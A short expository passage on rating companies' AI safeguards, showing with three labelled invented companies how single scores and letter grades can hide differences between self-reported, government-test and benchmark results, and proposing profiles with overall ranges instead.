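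A single overall score can hide the most useful information. Company A scored 70.5, but its safeguards stopped 90% of attacks in its own tests and only 60% in the government's. Another company could also score 70.5 with a self-report of 45, a government score of 90 and a benchmark score of 55. A buyer worried about skilled attackers should strongly prefer the second company, even though the overall scores are equal.

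Letter grades lose even more information. If a B required 70 points, Company A would earn one with 70.5. Moving five points of weight from the benchmark to the government test would lower its total to 69.75, just below a B. Barclay and colleagues cite simulations in which about 30% of US hospitals would change star rating from one year to the next by chance alone.

A profile, which shows each result separately, avoids these problems but takes more work to interpret. Someone comparing ten suppliers may average the columns by eye, giving them equal weight without having decided to. One remedy is a web page where readers set their own weights and see how the ranking changes.

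For the three invented companies, the rater could publish the separate results along with an overall range. The ranges below combine the government test's margin of error with the lowest and highest possible values for missing items.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 90 | 80 | Not published |
| Government test | 60 (50 to 70) | Not tested | 40 (30 to 50) |
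| Benchmark | 75 | 75 | 55 |
| Evidence available, by weight | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Overall range | 65 to 75 | 39 to 89 | 32 to 62 |

The rater can say with some confidence that Company A's safeguards did better than Company C's. The rater should not give Company B an overall grade, because its range covers half the scale.
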